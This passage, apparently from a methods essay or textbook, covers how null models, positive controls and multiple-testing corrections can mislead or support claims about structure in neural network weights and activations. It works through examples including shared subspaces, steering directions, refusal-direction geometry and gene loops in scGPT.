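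Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt every layer of the models except the first and last, using only these directions. Scores fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for vision transformers from the collection, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for models outside it.

The paper's main plot includes a reference curve for models with independent directions. If the 500 adapters were independent, they would resemble random vectors in a very high dimension, which are nearly perpendicular and equally long. Subtracting their mean leaves 499 directions that share the variance almost equally, so the top 16 would hold about 16/499 of it, or 3.2%. If each adapter's 16 rows are treated as separate data points, there are 8,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, and the Marchenko-Pastur law gives about 1% for random rows. The measured share clearly rules out independence.

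They also rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and these adapters performed much worse. But the leftover directions hold less of the variance, so adapters built from them would do worse whatever caused the sharing.

### Other ways to get a shared subspace

A few directions can explain most of the variance in independent data if the same coordinates have a larger scale in every row. Suppose each row has 768 independent random entries, and 16 of the coordinates have ten times the standard deviation of the others. Those 16 account for 1,600 of the 2,352 units of variance, or 68%. Transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually large values. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove this effect, and the study has no control for it. Shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the rows would control for it, because this keeps each coordinate's scale but destroys any correlation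 between coordinates.

A more serious problem arises when the networks being compared share a starting point. The paper describes the vision transformers as having varied initializations but lists them as fine-tuned versions of a single Google model. The Llama models are also fine-tuned versions, and all the adapters belong to one version of Mistral-7B. Critics online objected that models fine-tuned from the same weights are bound to resemble one another, so the subspace may be universal only among models with a common ancestor.

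Each fine-tuned model's matrix can be written as W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix and Δ is the change from fine-tuning. Only the version of the method that subtracts the average matrix cancels W₀. The simple PCA version subtracts only the average row, so nearly all of W₀ remains and 500 models contribute 500 near-copies of the same rows. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their centring differs from the idealized case in which W₀ cancels.

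Even when W₀ cancels, it returns during rebuilding because the method adds the mean back at the end. A model rebuilt from no directions would be the average of the fine-tuned models plus the task's own first and last layers. This model might already classify pictures well, so the accuracy of the rebuilt models means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

Permutation symmetry also suggests that ancestry matters. In independently trained transformers, the coordinates of the residual stream come in random order for the same reason that hidden units do. Kaushik and colleagues matched the shapes of the matrices, but not the order of their coordinates. If 500 independent models each concentrated their weights in 16 directions, the random orders would scatter those directions over the whole space. Only the direction with equal entries in every coordinate would be unchanged by the reordering.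 Apart from that one, the top 16 directions of the pooled rows would hold only a few percent of the variance, however similar the models were. A strong shared subspace found without alignment is therefore a sign that the models share an ancestor.

The adapters don't contain the pretrained weights, but they can still share a starting point. LoRA training normally starts B at zero and A at random values. If all 500 runs used the same random seed and changed A only slightly, the 500 A matrices would be near-copies of the same 16 rows, which fit into 16 directions. Kaushik and colleagues note that many pairs of factors give the same product BA, and that analysing the product would avoid this ambiguity. That would not remove the effect of a shared seed, because each row of BA is a combination of the 16 rows of A.

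A shared seed can't be the whole explanation. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine tasks using directions found in adapters for other tasks. The rebuilt adapters scored 55.8 on a measure of overlap with reference answers when the directions came from 50 adapters, and 72.3 when they came from 450, close to the original 73.7. A common set of random rows would have been easy to find with 50 adapters, so the new tasks must also depend on directions that only a larger collection reveals.

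### Networks trained from scratch

The current version of the paper includes networks without a common pretrained ancestor, which answers the critics more directly. Nine ResNet-50 classifiers were trained from random weights on different sets of pictures, including faces, medical scans and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them, each time using directions found in the other eight. When they kept 80% of the variance, the rebuilt classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

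But the data points here are individual convolution kernels, not rows of large matrices. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the space has only nine dimensions. In 36 of ResNet-50's 52 convolutional layers after the first, the kernels are 1 × 1, so the space has one dimension and there is no smaller subspace to find.

The 3 × 3 kernels have something in common. The number of coefficients reported for the 80% setting is fewer than two per kernel, while random kernels would need eight of the nine directions. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in all kinds of pictures, which favours smooth kernels. Rebuilding the networks from a fixed set of smooth patterns, chosen without looking at any network, would test this. The result doesn't carry over to transformers, because reordering a convolutional network's channels only changes the order of its kernels, so comparing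 kernels avoids the problem of unaligned coordinates that transformers have.

Another experiment used whole matrices from 20 networks, each trained from scratch to generate one 3D shape. The method kept as many directions as it needed to hold 95% of the variance, then rebuilt the weights from them. Rebuilding raised the networks' average error against the true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. Keeping 95% of the variance makes the rebuilt weights similar to the originals even if the networks share nothing, so the number of directions needed would be better evidence of shared structure.

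The study therefore rules out independence among the transformers in its large collections, but shared ancestry or shared scaling could still explain their similarity. For the image classifiers, it rules out a common pretrained model but not a general preference for smooth kernels. Independently pretrained transformers, such as the five GPT-2 Medium models with different random starts, would be a better test. Researchers would first have to align the models' hidden units and residual-stream coordinates, then compare the shared variance with that of rows after each row's coordinates had been shuffled separately. They would have to run the same alignment on the shuffled rows, because searching for the best match creates some similarity even in noise.

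## When the null model itself misleads

A null model can fail in two opposite ways. If it lacks something that every network has, almost any real network will differ significantly from it. If it already contains much of the structure being tested for, almost none will. Both mistakes are easy to miss because the p-value looks ordinary.

### Nulls that are too easy to beat

The failed shuffle test in *PhysSAE* is an example. Shuffling a physical quantity across the study's 4,000 held-out points gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. But neighbouring points have nearly equal values, so there are far fewer than 4,000 independent observations. Two unrelated quantities that each rise and fall a few times across the grid can easily have a correlation of 0.3. Every quantity had a correlation more than five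 standard deviations above those from its shuffles, including some quantities that untrained networks represented equally well. The best single feature passed for only 13 of 25 quantities when the comparison was with the untrained and other-equation networks.

Shuffling is a valid null only if the shuffled items would be interchangeable without the effect. Neighbouring grid points, tokens from the same document and near-identical pictures are not interchangeable. For documents, one remedy is to move each document's tokens as a block.

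Random directions can also be too weak a comparison for a direction fitted to data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then asked the models to explain their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which option the hint had named (R² = 0.95). In all three repetitions, changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation's next-word probabilities more than changing them along random directions with matching geometry did.

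Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the record of which option each hint named and fitted a new direction in the same way. The new direction produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the effect seemed to have little to do with the content of the hint. The random directions couldn't reveal this because they weren't fitted to anything.

### Nulls that almost nothing can beat

Scrambled data can keep much of the real structure. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines this problem for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Researchers often find the direction by averaging the differences in activations between paired contrasting prompts, such as a polite and a rude version of a request. One null model randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging.

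Suppose each difference has one part that all the pairs share and an equally long part that varies randomly between pairs. With n pairs, averaging with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of about √n, so adding pairs doesn't change their proportions. The resulting direction typically has a cosine of about 0.56 with the shared part or its opposite, compared with about 0.01 for a purely random direction in 4,096 dimensions. In one draw out of twenty, the cosine exceeds 0.89. The real direction is therefore compared with directions that resemble it or its opposite, some of which nearly match, so failing to outperform them is weak evidence that it does nothing special.

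Some of the 61–76% may have a similar origin, because the activations vary with the hint regardless of the labels. Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control to mean only that a causal claim is "not established".

A trained network also can't beat the null when every network scores near the maximum. One of the networks in *PhysSAE* solved the heat equation with an error of 0.1%, so it had clearly learned the solution. But a linear readout could recover that smooth solution almost perfectly from any of the networks, including untrained ones. The problem was solved by using a harder target, the diffusion term in the Burgers equation, whose solution develops a sharp shock. A readout from the trained network explained 66% of the variation in that term, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 8%.

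The massive activations of language models cause a less obvious failure. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how chat models decide to refuse requests. One test measured how much of a direction lies inside a three-dimensional "moral subspace", built from directions that separate texts by their moral content. The score is the length of the direction's projection onto the subspace, from 0 to 1, with the direction scaled to unit length. The null was a set of random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations.

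The 95th percentile of these null scores was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.36 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen, so a direction in Qwen would have to lie almost entirely inside the subspace to pass.

In Qwen, one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance of the activations, compared with 32% in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo-3. If the rest of Qwen's variance were spread over many directions, a random direction with matching covariance would typically have a cosine above 0.6 with that coordinate. Nearly all the null directions therefore point partly the same way, and any subspace that includes the coordinate captures much of each one. Qwen's directions for ethics and for moral content had a high cosine of 0.90, but this was below the 95th percentile for pairs of random directions, which was 0.995.

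### Two repairs that disagree

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, leave out the attention sinks, and recompute both the real directions and the null. To check the result, the study used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. Standardizing raised it from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 43 to 94 in OLMo-3. OLMo-3 gave the same conclusions before and after. That is reassuring, but only up to a point, since OLMo-3 had no dominant coordinate to repair.

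Standardizing also changes what is being tested, because it shrinks large coordinates even if they are large for a meaningful reason. An alternative is to remove every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one test of the refusal direction, the two methods gave opposite answers.

| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize every coordinate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
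| Remove the dominant coordinates | 0.21 | 0.45–0.55 |

The refusal direction's score hardly changed. The conclusion reversed because the controls' scores changed, so it depended entirely on the choice of comparison. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no fix to the null model can settle such a case, and recommends measuring at another position in the prompt or changing the prompt's format.

### Positive controls

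A positive control is a case where the structure is known to be present, so a working test should detect it. Without one, a researcher who gets a negative result can't tell whether the structure is absent or the test is unable to find it.

Reblitz-Richardson took directions in OLMo-3 already known to be moral and projected each onto the subspace built from the others. Just before the model's reply, where the refusal decision appears in the activations, these positive controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Because known moral directions also fail this test, a low score for the refusal direction is not evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

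This time the cause was the low effective dimension of the activations, not a dominant coordinate. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance, and standardizing lowered the null only to 0.52. The activations at that position had a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space of about 15 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace typically captures √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of the length of an arbitrary direction. The positive controls scored about what chance would give.

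A low participation ratio doesn't always ruin the test. In GPT-OSS-20B the ratio was also low, but the positive controls still scored higher than the null (0.53 versus 0.48). Running the positive control is therefore safer than relying on a cut-off for the number of dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that all the examples come from one research program and include only failures that somebody caught.

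### Testing every matrix in a model

A Llama-style model with 32 blocks has seven large weight matrices in each block, four for attention and three for the MLP, so testing each matrix once takes 224 tests. If none of the matrices had structure, about 11 would still appear significant at the 5% level and could be mistaken for structured ones.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%, but it lowers the threshold to 0.00022. A p-value that low requires at least 4,479 shuffles of each matrix, or about a million singular value decompositions for the whole model.

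The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the matrices that a researcher reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/m,

and reports the first i matrices. If half of the 224 matrices beat all their shuffles, 39 shuffles each are enough.

This guarantee is about an average over many repetitions of the study, so the share of false positives in any one study can be higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which applies a related method, overstates the guarantee when it suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

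The tests on one network also depend on each other, because its matrices were trained together. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows for some kinds of dependence but not all. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, allows for any kind. For m tests, it divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 6 when m is 224.

The choice of procedure can make a large difference. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) tested the 45 pairs that ten classes can form, separately for each layer and stage of training. The usual procedure gave 2,707 positive results, and the stricter one kept 254, all from the earliest stage. But the study's p-values couldn't go below 2/256. For pairs at that minimum to count as positive, the usual procedure needs 8 of the 45 to reach it, and the stricter one needs 31. Many results may have disappeared because the p-values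 were coarse, not because the effects were weak.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Multiple testing is harder to notice when a paper reports only the best result. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, those trained on images and those trained on text represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Researchers often measure this by comparing every layer in one network with every layer in the other and reporting the highest similarity score.

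Larger models tend to have more layers, so the highest score across all pairs of layers is more likely to be high by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and the highest of 144 independent noise scores averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A 24-layer and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs, and the average maximum rises to about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

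Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, included the search for the highest score in their null model. They shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, used the same shuffle in every layer, recomputed all the scores and took the highest again. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks agree on which items are nearest neighbours. The evidence for convergence therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

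Testing several statistics raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing several layers does. If a researcher computes the tail exponent, the kurtosis, the number of outliers and the gap ratio for one noise matrix, and the four tests are independent, at least one will be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time.

The most reliable remedy is to make the choices before seeing the results. After developing its methods on some equations, *PhysSAE* recorded five predictions and their scoring code with a timestamp before training networks on three new equations. Most predictions required the trained network to beat the 95th percentile of the null by at least 0.05. One was a negative control, a quantity expected not to pass because any network should represent it. All five predictions held.

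This result could also arise if the hidden layer just repeats the network's output, from which one could calculate some terms of the equation. A simple formula based on position, time and the output explained 81–96% of the variation in the advection terms, so the hidden layer's success on those terms is not very informative. The formula explained only 36–70% of the variation in the diffusion terms, whereas the hidden layer explained about 99%.

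### Tiny p-values for tiny effects

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, so the sampling error of its kurtosis is about 0.0012. A kurtosis of 3.01 would therefore be eight standard deviations above the Gaussian value. Rows whose scales differ by about 3% would be enough to produce that value, and a difference that small would not count as a discovery.

An effect divided by the spread of the null can be large even when the effect is too small to matter, because the spread can be almost zero, as it was for the n-cut of ResNet-50's shuffles. It is more useful to report the difference in the statistic's own units and to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

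A large effect doesn't remove the need for a null model either. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI agent propose and test 141 hypotheses, mainly about scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Many tested whether some geometric feature helps identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. At least 15 hypotheses showed large improvements that disappeared under stricter nulls. One improved on the baseline in all six splits of the data, by one of the largest margins in the study, but exceeded its null in only one of them. In another series, adding more biological annotations raised the improvement from 0.094 to 0.134, while the share of tests that exceeded the null fell from all to none. The annotations were partly correlated with what the null preserved, so the null explained more of the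 effect as the effect grew.

### Matching the null to the claim

The table lists common claims about trained networks, a suitable null model for each, and another explanation that rejecting the null would not rule out.

| Claim | Null model | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier singular values | The same weights, shuffled within rows if neurons differ in scale | Common input directions that shaped the weights without being useful |
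| Heavy-tailed spectrum | Random matrices of the same shape, filled from the layer's own weights | Large training steps, or memorization |
| High kurtosis in the residual stream | Random rotations | The optimizer, or separate normalization factors for each coordinate |
| Modular wiring | Shuffles that keep each neuron's total connection strength | Memorization, or groups with no separate function |
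| Readable directions | Equally many random directions, biased towards the same parts of the stream and labelled blind | A correct label for a direction that later layers ignore |
| Subspace shared by many networks | Independently trained networks with each row's coordinates shuffled, then aligned like the real ones | A general preference of the architecture or type of data |

The last row's requirement of independent training is easy to underestimate. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the weights of an MLP in a Qwen model before and after the model was trained as an assistant, and found a cosine of almost exactly 1. Reordering one copy's hidden units, which doesn't change what it computes, reduced the cosine to 0.002.

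### One finding, four nulls

In this invented example, a language model has a 4,096-by-1,024 layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and whose largest singular value is 2.60. A researcher compares the layer with 999 draws from each of the first three nulls and with 19 networks trained on the same text with its words shuffled.

| Null model | Largest singular value in the null | p-value | Claim the researcher can make |
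|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | Up to 1.93 | 0.001 | The weights aren't Gaussian noise of equal variance |
| Shuffle of all weights | Up to 2.10 | 0.001 | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Shuffle within rows | Up to 2.35 | 0.001 | It matters beyond differences in scale between output neurons |
| Training on scrambled text | 2.41 to 2.88, with 7 of 19 at or above 2.60 | 0.40 | No claim about word order |

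After the first comparison, a few extreme weights could still have explained the outlier. The full shuffle ruled out that explanation but not larger weights in some output neurons, which the row shuffle then ruled out. Those results still hold after the last comparison, so the outlier is real. But training on scrambled text often produces one just as large, so the researcher can't attribute its size to grammar or anything else that depends on word order.

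If all 19 control networks had scored below 2.60, the p-value would have been 0.05, the lowest that 19 networks allow. The researcher could then have said that word order probably contributes to the outlier, but not that the model uses the outlier to process grammar.

Kendiukhov found that genes form loops in scGPT's activation space. In lung tissue, 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than copies with shuffled features, and in two other datasets all 12 did. Kendiukhov then linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links per gene. The loop structure did not significantly exceed this null in any of 24 tests.

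Kendiukhov infers that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. The null may also have been too hard to beat. In a real arrangement of points, two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, and the resulting triangles fill in small loops. Rewiring breaks up most of these triangles, so the rewired graphs may have more open loops than any real arrangement could. Comparing arrangements of points known to contain loops with their rewired copies would show whether this null can be beaten at all.

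### Several explanations that beat the same null

Rejecting a null model doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with random directions of the same length, with directions fitted to shuffled labels, and with directions that disturbed unrelated outputs just as much. The mean effect was 0.124 for the real directions and almost zero for the controls. But the paper warns that a successful direction may not be the only representation of the behaviour.

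Suppose v is a direction that makes a model more polite, and w is a perpendicular direction that later layers ignore. Adding v + w then has the same effect as adding v. If w is three times as long as v, the cosine between v and v + w is only 0.32, yet we can't tell from the model's behaviour which of them is "the politeness direction". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that very different directions could have indistinguishable effects.

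Two contradictory explanations can also both beat the same null model. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and both are active on the same inputs. Keeping only A reproduces the network's answers, and so does keeping only B. Each neuron would easily outperform a thousand randomly chosen ones, so one researcher could report that the network relies on A and another that it relies on B. Testing more random neurons wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Removing A and B separately and then together would resolve it, because the answers change only when both are removed.

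*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as a deeper problem than false positives, and recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of just one. Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm, which better methods will eventually find. The paper replies that even if so, the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, and it can't choose between A and B.

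### Exploration without a test

Not every observation needs a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This is sensible because plotting a spectrum or reading a word list takes minutes, while training 19 control networks can take more compute than a small research group has. If every hunch had to pass such a test before anyone mentioned it, few people would look for unexpected patterns.

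The exemption ends when someone presents the pattern as a finding. Data that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it, because the researcher noticed the pattern for being strong in that data. Kendiukhov's 141 hypotheses show how hard it is to keep exploration separate from confirmation. Roughly 27 passed their main null, whereas about seven would have passed a 5% test by chance if none had been true. But the AI agent chose new hypotheses based on earlier results and built many of them on the same successful measure, so the 27 aren't independent successes. Testing them on tissues the agent never used would give a better estimate of how many are real.
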